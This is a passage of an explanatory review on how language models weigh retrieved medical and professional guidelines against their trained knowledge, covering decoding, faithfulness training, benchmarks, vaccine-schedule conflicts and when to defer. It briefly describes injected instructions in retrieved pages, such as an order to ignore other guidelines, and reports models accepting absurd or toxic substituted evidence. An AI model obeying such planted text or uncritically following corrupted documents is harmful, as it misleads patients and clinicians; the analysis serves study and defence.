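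The newer method amplifies the instruction to use the passage separately from the passage itself. For each possible word, it calculates

s(y) = ℓ + γ_D (ℓ − ℓ_D) + γ_E (ℓ − ℓ_E)

where ℓ is the log-probability of the word under the normal prompt. For ℓ_D, the prompt tells the model to ignore the passage, and for ℓ_E it contains an unrelated passage. Lee and colleagues found that the instruction matters mainly when the passage contradicts memory. They therefore amplify it twice as much as the passage, with γ_D = 1 and γ_E = 0.5. The price is a third run of the model at every step.

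All these decoding methods need the probabilities of possible next words, which many commercial services don't provide. The strongest models also have less room to improve, because they already follow a single clear document nearly every time. Even for the smaller models that researchers can modify, Augenstein reports that her group compared prompting, decoding and internal interventions and found that none was clearly best.

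### Training for faithfulness to the document

Developers can also train a model to prefer the document, so that no adjustment is needed afterwards. *Context-DPO* (2024) does this with direct preference optimization, which the DriftMedQA experiments also used. The training data are pairs of answers about deliberately false passages. The preferred answer reasons from the passage to its false conclusion, and the rejected answer departs from the passage.

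The benefit may not carry over to other kinds of questions. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), this training raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on one set of false-passage questions from 58.2% to 72.9%, but accuracy fell from 52.0% to 37.5% on a multiple-choice test that also used false passages.

Si and colleagues use reinforcement learning instead. The model writes several answers to each question, software scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more probable. The researchers built 10,000 questions from a public database of facts. Some of the accompanying passages state the answer directly, while others require several steps of reasoning, include irrelevant text or contradict a real fact.

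For every question, the model writes its reasoning, a long answer and a short answer. It earns a point if the short answer is correct and another for the right format. To check the long answer, the software replaces the original passage with the long answer, and the model earns a third point if it can still work out the correct short answer. When only short answers counted, models tended to copy fragments of the passage and lose the ability to write full answers.

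Si and colleagues report that this improved Llama 3 8B's overall score on 11 tasks by 22.6%, and that a model with 7 billion parameters outperformed GPT-4o. That comparison is hard to interpret, because several of the tests reward a model for accepting false claims. GPT-4o's score of 42.7% on one set of questions with false passages could partly reflect a useful refusal to believe those passages. In *SI-FACT*, Fu (2025) had Llama 3 8B generate its own faithful and unfaithful training examples, and reports recall of the passage's answers 6.2% higher than with the best alternative method.

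Ordinary assistant training has inconsistent effects, which can be just as large. Fouilhé and colleagues found that it shifted Qwen3 models about 13 points away from memory and the standard Ministral assistants 21 points toward it.

Reinforcement learning can also fail to teach a behavior that the model rarely tries. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured this limit in a puzzle world in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. Small models learned from millions of games that a key usually opens a chest, but that occasionally the lock has changed and only a hammer works. Reinforcement learning taught them to switch tools at the right time if they already tried the hammer often enough. When the switch appeared in at most one of 232 relevant decisions in the original games, none of 90 training runs learned it, and training made the switch even rarer.

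The useful count is the number of groups of attempts in which the rare action succeeds at least once. If an attempt has probability *p* of doing so and each group has *N* attempts, the expected count is

Σ [1 − (1 − p)^N]

summed over all groups. In these experiments, about 35 successful groups gave a run an even chance of learning the switch. A run with 6,400 groups of 16 attempts would reach about 34 if one attempt in 3,000 succeeded. More training helped, and 15 of 20 runs learned the one-in-232 switch with four to eight times as many attempts.

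Language models usually follow a document often enough for rewards to reinforce the habit. Rarer behavior, such as declining to write the subpoena letter under the amended Standard 1.02, could be harder to reinforce. If a model never declines during training, rewards can't make it decline more often. The puzzle contained no documents and its models were tiny, so the number 35 shouldn't be applied to retrieval, but the same obstacle could arise.

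### Writing a revision into the weights

Developers can also teach a model the guideline revisions directly, instead of teaching it to follow documents. Huang and colleagues did this with 2026 cancer guidelines from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an American alliance of cancer centers. They asked Qwen3-4B whether each current recommendation was correct. When it rejected one, they recorded the alternative it gave and how that differed from the current recommendation. Another model turned these records into training questions.

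The researchers compared four question formats with the same content. The most successful was extended matching, in which several patient cases share one list of possible answers, so the model has to tell similar recommendations apart. The table shows the results on 1,992 cancer-staging cases and on HealthBench Professional, a test based on clinicians' real chats, where a higher score is better.

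| Update method | Correct stage | Correct stage and reasoning | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 50.7% | 0.247 |
| Training, extended matching | 64.8% | 59.6% | 0.263 |
| Training, short answers | 62.7% | 52.1% | 0.253 |
| Training, multiple selection | 61.7% | 55.1% | 0.243 |
| Training, fill in the blank | 61.5% | 50.9% | 0.237 |
| Simple retrieval | 59.6% | 47.2% | 0.177 |
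| Retrieval with training on compressed passages | 60.0% | 52.0% | 0.195 |
| Knowledge editing, RECIPE | 63.8% | 49.2% | 0.099 |
| Knowledge editing, AlphaEdit | 57.9% | 48.0% | 0.087 |

Training in any format gave more correct stages than either form of retrieval. Extended matching still did better when the other formats covered as many cases, which took about 2.7 times as much training text, so its advantage didn't come simply from seeing more cases. It also improved a larger model, Qwen3-14B, from 58.7% to 67.8%.

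Knowledge editing had the worst side effects. The editing method RECIPE produced nearly as many correct stages as the best training format, but the model's HealthBench score fell by more than half. Augenstein warns that editing can erase rarely mentioned facts because a model stores many facts in overlapping form. This might explain part of the drop in score.

These results don't establish that training is better than retrieval for replacing an old rule. Only 2.5% of the cases, or about 50, would have a different answer under an earlier staging rule. On those, extended matching raised accuracy from 56% to 62%, or about three cases. The model generated the "outdated" answers in the training questions, and they didn't have to come from an earlier guideline. Much of the overall gain may therefore come from practice in applying staging rules to patients.

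The retrieval system was also basic. It gave the model the three closest passages for every question, which might explain why the model did worse on HealthBench, where many questions probably needed no extra text. A better search could have narrowed the gap.

### When to change the weights

Changing the weights seems most useful for a small model that has to apply many connected rules, as in cancer staging, and for rules that stay in force long enough to justify the work. Once a model has learned the current rule, its knowledge also no longer conflicts with a current document.

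Retrieval is better suited than training to standards that change often. According to Huang and colleagues, the network revises its liver cancer guideline one to three times a year and its main lung cancer guideline four to six times. In a benchmark built from the 2024 versions, 92.2% of the liver cancer questions still agree with current guidance, but only 43.8% of the lung cancer questions do. A hospital that relied on training would have to write new questions, retrain the model and check for side effects every few months. With retrieval, it would only need to add the new document and mark the old one as superseded.

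Retrieval is also better suited to past cases, because a date filter can select the wording of Standard 1.02 that governs each case. A model trained to give the amended wording might not follow the older text when it applies.

There is little evidence on combining fine-tuning with retrieval. In DriftMedQA, all three small models did best with both, but the test covered the same recommendations as the training. Huang and colleagues didn't add retrieval to their trained models. A fairer test would be to train a model on half of a set of revisions and then give it the text of all of them. If the model improved only on the trained half, it would have learned those particular revisions, but if it also improved on the other half, it would have become better at applying guideline text, which could still help after the next revision.

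## When a model should defer to a retrieved guideline

Making a model rely more on retrieved text helps only if the text is sound. The fifth premise is therefore that the retrieved guideline deserves to be followed. This premise can be false even when the other four are true, as was arguably the case with the 2002 wording of Standard 1.02.

### Genuine, authoritative and right

The premise combines three claims: that the document is genuine, that its issuer has authority over the case, and that the norm is right. They can come apart:

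| Text in the prompt | Genuine? | Authority over the case? | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis B guideline in which someone has changed 2,000 IU/mL to 200 | No | No | No |
| Psychologists' ethics code, in a complaint against a psychiatrist | Yes | No | Possibly |
| 2002 wording of Standard 1.02, for an order from 2009 | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |

Software can largely check that a document is genuine, for example by fetching it from the issuer's own website. The document's authority depends on its issuer and jurisdiction as well as its dates, which a good search already filters by. The American Psychological Association and the American Psychiatric Association are both called the APA, so a search for "APA ethics code" could return a genuine code for the wrong profession. Even when a document is genuine and has authority, a database label cannot establish that its norms are right.

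A document can also be authoritative on one question but not on a closely related one. In the United States, a drug's official label limits what the manufacturer may claim about the drug. Kaul and Khurshid point out that courts have repeatedly held that labels don't set the standard of care. Labels also don't discuss off-label use, which is prescribing a drug for a purpose the label doesn't list. In some fields, off-label use makes up 30% to 80% of prescribing.

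To show what can go wrong, Kaul and Khurshid used the published case of a 28-year-old woman whose recurrent pancreatitis cleared up after she took ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug. They wrote a multiple-choice question about her and ran two automatic checks that other researchers had used to build a medical benchmark. In both checks, Gemini compared the proposed answers with the drug's label and approved "ineffective" as correct. With the case report attached, Gemini chose "effective, with low certainty", but it still rejected the drug for an invented patient whose pancreatitis seemed to come from alcohol. Gemini could evidently reason about the drug, but the prompt required it to treat the label as the truth about a question that labels don't cover.

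### The argument for deference

One reason for a model to defer to a published standard over its own judgment is that someone is accountable for the standard. A professional association issues its code under its own name, and its members can protest, vote to amend it or leave. Nobody adopted the norms that a model learned in training. If professional norms should come from accountable bodies, a model should apply the norms those bodies publish instead of its own.

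But following a standard can also help people avoid responsibility. Kaul and Khurshid write that under American malpractice law, following a guideline may clear a doctor, while departing from one doesn't in itself show negligence. They warn that answers built on guidelines can therefore be "merely defensible rather than accurate". A more serious example is the loophole that the 2002 wording of Standard 1.02 helped create for psychologists.

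The second reason to defer is expertise. A guideline panel has reviewed the trials, whereas a model has learned from text of mixed age and quality. Someone who knows less than a source and can't check its claims usually does better to follow it.

Deferring to a guideline is difficult because the panel writes for patients in general. Kaul and Khurshid cite large studies in which doctors followed guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time. Some departures come from outdated training, but others may be good judgment, since another study found that doctors may follow guidelines less often when they treat their own relatives. Expertise also counts for less in ethics, because no trial can show whether a psychologist should obey an order.

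Whether a model should override a guideline depends on how often the model is right when its answer differs from the guideline's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a guideline gives the right advice in 95 of 100 cases. The model's answer differs in four of the five cases where the guideline is wrong, and is right in all four. It also differs in ten of the 95 cases where the guideline is right.

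| Policy | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always follow the guideline | 95 |
| Follow the model whenever it objects | 85 + 4 = 89 |
| Follow the model whenever it objects, with two false objections instead of ten | 93 + 4 = 97 |

If all errors are equally harmful, overriding a guideline helps only when sound objections outnumber false ones. A model can be much less reliable than that and still be useful if it tells the user about its objections. A doctor who read all 14 objections would find four real errors, which could be well worth the time.

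The last reason is predictability. If every model answers from the same published text, users can check the answer and plan around it, whereas answers from memory can vary with small changes in a question's wording. The drawback is that every user with an unusual case gets the same wrong answer. Many standards also leave room for judgment. Two careful models could disagree about which "reasonable steps" Standard 1.02 requires, so following the text doesn't guarantee the same answer.

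### Implausible evidence

Models often accept a document that their own knowledge should lead them to doubt. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) started with 203 questions comparing medical treatments, each with reports of real clinical trials. They replaced one treatment's name throughout the question and reports with an invented word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object or a toxic substance. They gave the resulting 809 items to nine models, which could answer that an outcome was higher, lower, no different or uncertain.

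Without the trial reports, the models chose "uncertain" more often, so they had some knowledge they could have used. When given the reports, they answered much as they had for the real treatments, and none refused. Some reinterpreted the absurd item to make it fit. In one report, "SIM card" had replaced the name of a real treatment, and a model suggested that it might mean a flat and possibly absorbable material. For the toxic substances, up to 80% of answers showed no sign that the model had noticed a problem.

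A prompt that encouraged skepticism raised each model's average rate of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points over its rate for the real treatments. When the researchers explicitly warned two small models that the evidence was implausible, the models mentioned the problem more often but still mostly followed the reports.

The wording of the question may explain some of this. The models were asked what the outcome was "given these studies", so a model that read the altered reports correctly and answered from them arguably did what the user asked. Asking whether a patient should take the treatment would be a better test of safety. The models were also from 2025 or earlier, and those from the two leading commercial developers in the test were small, fast models. Still, a good answer to the original question would have reported the result and added that the documents were probably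 corrupt.

### Using a correct page and resisting a misleading one

A model that ignored every document would pass a test of resistance to misleading documents, so a fair test must also measure whether the model uses good ones. Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025) measured both in *HealthContradict*. For 81 health questions, such as whether coffee can help people lose weight, they assembled 920 pairs of web pages that gave opposite answers. Experts had already established the right answers from scientific evidence.

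The models answered yes or no from memory, with the correct page, with the misleading page, and with both pages in either order. The table gives the percentage of right answers for six of the eight models.

| Model | Memory | Correct page | Misleading page | Both, correct first | Both, misleading first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 97.5 | 64.5 | 94.5 | 81.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.2 | 95.5 | 42.3 | 83.3 | 78.8 |
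| Meditron3-8B | 82.4 | 91.1 | 60.8 | 79.6 | 79.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.9 | 70.0 | 37.8 | 59.6 | 54.4 |
| Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B | 83.8 | 87.6 | 41.5 | 70.2 | 63.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3 | 76.7 | 54.7 | 66.0 | 68.5 |

The right answer was "no" for 73.5% of the pairs, so a model that always answered "no" would have come close to the scores from memory.

Zhang and colleagues also calculated two failure rates:

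over-reliance on memory = wrong both from memory and with the correct page / wrong from memory

vulnerability to misleading context = right from memory but wrong with the misleading page / right from memory

Meditron3-8B is a version of Llama-3.1-8B with extra medical training. It kept a wrong answer despite being given the correct page in 38.3% of cases, compared with 66.5% for Llama. It abandoned a right answer after being given the misleading page in 31.9% of cases, compared with 58.7% for Llama, although the reported counts of changed answers imply about 29% and 52%.

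One question was whether cell phones cause cancer. From memory, both models correctly answered "no" with a probability of a little over 70%. After reading the misleading page, Llama answered "yes" with a probability of 87%, while Meditron3-8B still answered "no" with a probability of 59%.

GPT-4o was the best of the eight models both at using the correct page and at resisting the misleading one. Several smaller models scored higher from memory, so greater knowledge doesn't explain this result. A model can therefore get better at telling good documents from bad ones, rather than only trusting all documents more or less.

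Medical training doesn't reliably teach a model when to defer to a retrieved guideline. The Meditron version of Qwen made better use of correct pages than ordinary Qwen but was more easily misled. In the study by Mo and colleagues, the one medical model was no more sensitive to absurd treatments than the others.

The prompt also included an instruction to answer from the page provided, so a model that repeated a misleading page was following instructions. The benchmark counts that as an error, which is reasonable for a patient who wants the truth but less so for someone who wants to know what the page claims.

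### A guideline as evidence and as an instruction

A retrieved code is evidence of what a norm is. Any commands in it, such as "psychologists take reasonable steps" or "treat adults with a viral load above 2,000 IU/mL", are addressed to professionals, and a model reads them to find out what a professional should do. If a retrieved page contains a sentence addressed to the model, such as an order to ignore all other guidelines, that sentence is evidence that someone has tampered with the page.

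OpenAI and Anthropic have both written this distinction into their rules. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, gave quoted text, attachments and tool outputs no authority by default, so a model was to treat any instructions in them as information. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models applies the same rule to documents, search results and tool outputs. Claude is also meant to judge how far to trust these sources, for example by relying on a well-established tool more than on a dubious website.

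Under rules like these, a hospital that instructs a model to follow the WHO guideline gives that guideline an authority it wouldn't have as a search result. This fits the three-regimes study, in which an instruction about sources changed the models' answers more than anything else did.

A model told to apply a guideline can do so without endorsing the result by naming the guideline in its answer. "Under the 2002 wording, Standard 1.02 permits this" is true even if the standard shouldn't permit it, whereas "You may do this" is the model's own advice. Naming the guideline also lets the reader notice if it is the wrong one.

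### A current guideline that doesn't fit the patient

Kaul and Khurshid describe an 87-year-old woman with heart failure, an irregular heartbeat, low potassium and swollen feet, who often did not take her medicines. She was taking diltiazem, which can cause swelling, and furosemide to relieve the swelling, but furosemide lowers potassium. Doctors call it a prescribing cascade when they treat a drug's side effect as a new disease and add more drugs.

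The researchers gave her case to OpenEvidence, a service that answers doctors' questions from guidelines and other medical literature. It recommended a higher dose of furosemide and additional drugs, in a plan it labeled guideline-directed. Her physician instead stopped the diltiazem, lowered the furosemide and reduced the number of pills, and successfully treated both the heart condition and the swelling. Two versions of ChatGPT made for medical users also missed the cascade, although they identified her missed doses as relevant.

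One case can't establish how often this happens, and a model might miss a prescribing cascade even without a retrieved guideline. But the case shows why following the current guideline isn't enough. Guidelines rarely cover cascades, because the right treatment depends on the order in which doctors added the drugs. A model should check whether the patient falls outside the group the recommendation was written for, and whether the history gives another explanation for the symptom. If either is true, it can state the recommendation and explain why it may not apply.

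Current benchmarks may discourage models from departing from a guideline, even for a good reason. Kaul and Khurshid found that about 86% of HealthBench Professional's grading criteria on clinical facts or decisions came directly from a passage in a guideline or similar document, so a model that departed from the guideline could lose points.

### Two bodies that disagree about vaccines

Since 2025, the US government and the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the main professional society for pediatricians, have disagreed about childhood vaccines. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sets the federal schedule with advice from an expert panel, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. removed all 17 members of the panel and appointed replacements.

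| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | The new panel recommends against a combined measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox vaccine for children under four |
| 5 January 2026 | The CDC cuts the routine childhood vaccines from 17 to 11 without consulting the panel |
| 16 March 2026 | A federal judge blocks the cut, sets aside the new panel's votes and bars 13 of its members from serving |
| 10 August 2026 | President Trump signs an executive order that calls for similar cuts |
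| 6 October 2026 | An appeals court hears the government's challenge to the ruling on the panel's members |

Lee (2025) covered the September vote in *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here’s What to Know*. The government didn't appeal the parts of the March ruling that restored the old schedule, according to Raymond (2026) in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*. The executive order didn't replace that schedule either. Mosbergen (2026) explains in *What Trump’s Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines* that such an order can direct agencies but isn't itself a law, and that vaccine recommendations go through a separate legal process. The federal schedule in force in August 2026 was therefore the one from July 2025.

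That schedule recommends routine vaccines against 16 diseases. It leaves the decision to vaccinate healthy children against COVID-19 to families and their clinicians, while the AAP recommends the vaccine for all children aged 6 to 23 months. The two bodies' published recommendations differed much more between January and March, when the CDC also no longer recommended that all children be vaccinated against flu, rotavirus, hepatitis A, hepatitis B and respiratory syncytial virus.

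A model could easily get this wrong because the January schedule and the August order are both genuine and both newer than the schedule in force. The January schedule came from the right agency, and the August order, which is newer still, came from the president. More changes may follow, because the health department has also asked the public how it should categorize vaccines, as Mogensen reported in *Trump administration quietly signals possible changes coming to childhood vaccine schedule* in late August.

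Which body has authority depends on what the parent is asking. The federal schedule influences insurance coverage, but each state sets its own school vaccine requirements. States are increasingly separating their policies from federal recommendations, according to *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organization KFF. Neither the CDC nor the AAP can dictate what medical advice a doctor gives.

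The case also weakens the argument from expertise, because an advisory panel can keep its name after all its members are replaced. The judge found that Kennedy had chosen "distinctly unqualified" people and had broken a law that requires balanced panels. At the appeal hearing, some judges questioned the order, and the chief judge said it didn't explain why barring the members was legally justified. A model can't settle that dispute, but it can report that a court had set aside the panel's votes.

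Researchers could use these documents to test how models handle a real disagreement between authorities. They could give a model the federal schedule in force, the January schedule and the AAP's recommendations, vary their order, and ask about a healthy one-year-old. The order could matter a great deal, since GPT-4o lost 13 points in HealthContradict when the misleading page came before the correct one.

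### A code that permits what it once forbade

A new edition of a professional code may permit something that an earlier edition forbade on moral grounds. If a model that learned the earlier edition objects, it may be repeating an outdated rule or making a sound moral judgment. The same problem arises with the safety judges that were slow to adopt new policies, because a judge that resists a bad policy behaves the same way as one that has failed to learn a good policy.

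A model that objects to a revised guideline can check whether its reason still applies. For example, a code might once have forbidden therapists to accept any gift from a client but now allow small ones. If the model objects only because the code forbids gifts, the revision has removed that reason. The old ban may also have had a moral purpose, such as preventing therapists from exploiting clients, but the drafters presumably knew that and judged small gifts harmless. The model has little reason to think it has weighed the matter better.

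The interrogation order is different because the reason to object is the harm that a week without sleep does to the detainee, which no edition of the code can change. Standard 1.02 came close to the imagined case in 2002, when it began to permit following the law. A good answer in 2005 would have reported that permission and its human-rights qualification accurately, but the model could still have declined to help plan the sleep deprivation.

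A model's moral convictions also come from training, though, and much of the training text predates the revision. A strong conviction may therefore be an old professional norm that the model has learned well. A model that refused whenever a code became more permissive would sometimes hold its users to rules that their profession was right to drop. It seems safer for the model to refuse only when other people could be seriously harmed, and otherwise to state its objection and leave the decision to the professional. The 2010 amendment to Standard 1.02 set a similar limit.

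### Four ways to respond

A developer could give a model one of four simple policies for conflicts like these. The table shows how each would handle three of the cases.

| Policy | COVID-19 vaccine for a healthy one-year-old, August 2026 | The 87-year-old heart patient | The interrogation order, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the newest text | Follows an executive order that hadn't changed the schedule | Misses the cascade | Excuses the psychologist |
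| Obey the named authority | Gives the CDC's position and omits the AAP's | Misses the cascade | Excuses the psychologist |
| Report the disagreement with dates | Gives both positions | Finds no disagreement to report | Notes that the 1992 edition lacked the permission |
| Refer to a professional | Sends the parent to a pediatrician | Doesn't help the doctor who asked | Sends her to colleagues who read the same code |

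Obeying the newest text fails for revisions that a court has blocked, as well as for drafts and codes that haven't taken effect.

Obeying a named authority is more predictable, and it suits a hospital that has chosen its guidelines. But someone has to choose the authority, and the choice can go out of date. Brown (2026) reports in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance* that many American pediatricians have stopped sending families to the CDC as a trusted source. A system set up in 2024 to follow the CDC would have kept following it through the January cuts.

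Reporting the disagreement is the most informative policy when reputable professional bodies differ. However, it can give a fringe group the same weight as a national society, and it gives two recommendations to a parent who wanted one. It also doesn't help when the only available guideline is a poor fit.

Referring the user to a professional makes sense when the answer depends on an examination or on facts the user can't supply. As a general policy, it mostly leaves the choice of guideline to someone else. Some pediatricians now write their own vaccine guidance, so the advice a parent gets may depend on which doctor they see. A doctor who asks the model a question is already a professional, so a referral leaves them with the same question.

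A sensible default would be to start with the named authority's current guideline, attribute it, and report a disagreement only when another body recognized in the field takes a different position. The model should also mention any fact about the case that the guideline doesn't seem to cover. For the one-year-old in August 2026, it could answer that the CDC's schedule leaves the decision about the COVID-19 vaccine to the parents and their clinician, that the AAP recommends the vaccine for every child of that age, and that the executive order of 10 August had not changed the schedule. It could then ask whether the child has any condition that raises the risk from COVID-19, because the answer might make the disagreement irrelevant.
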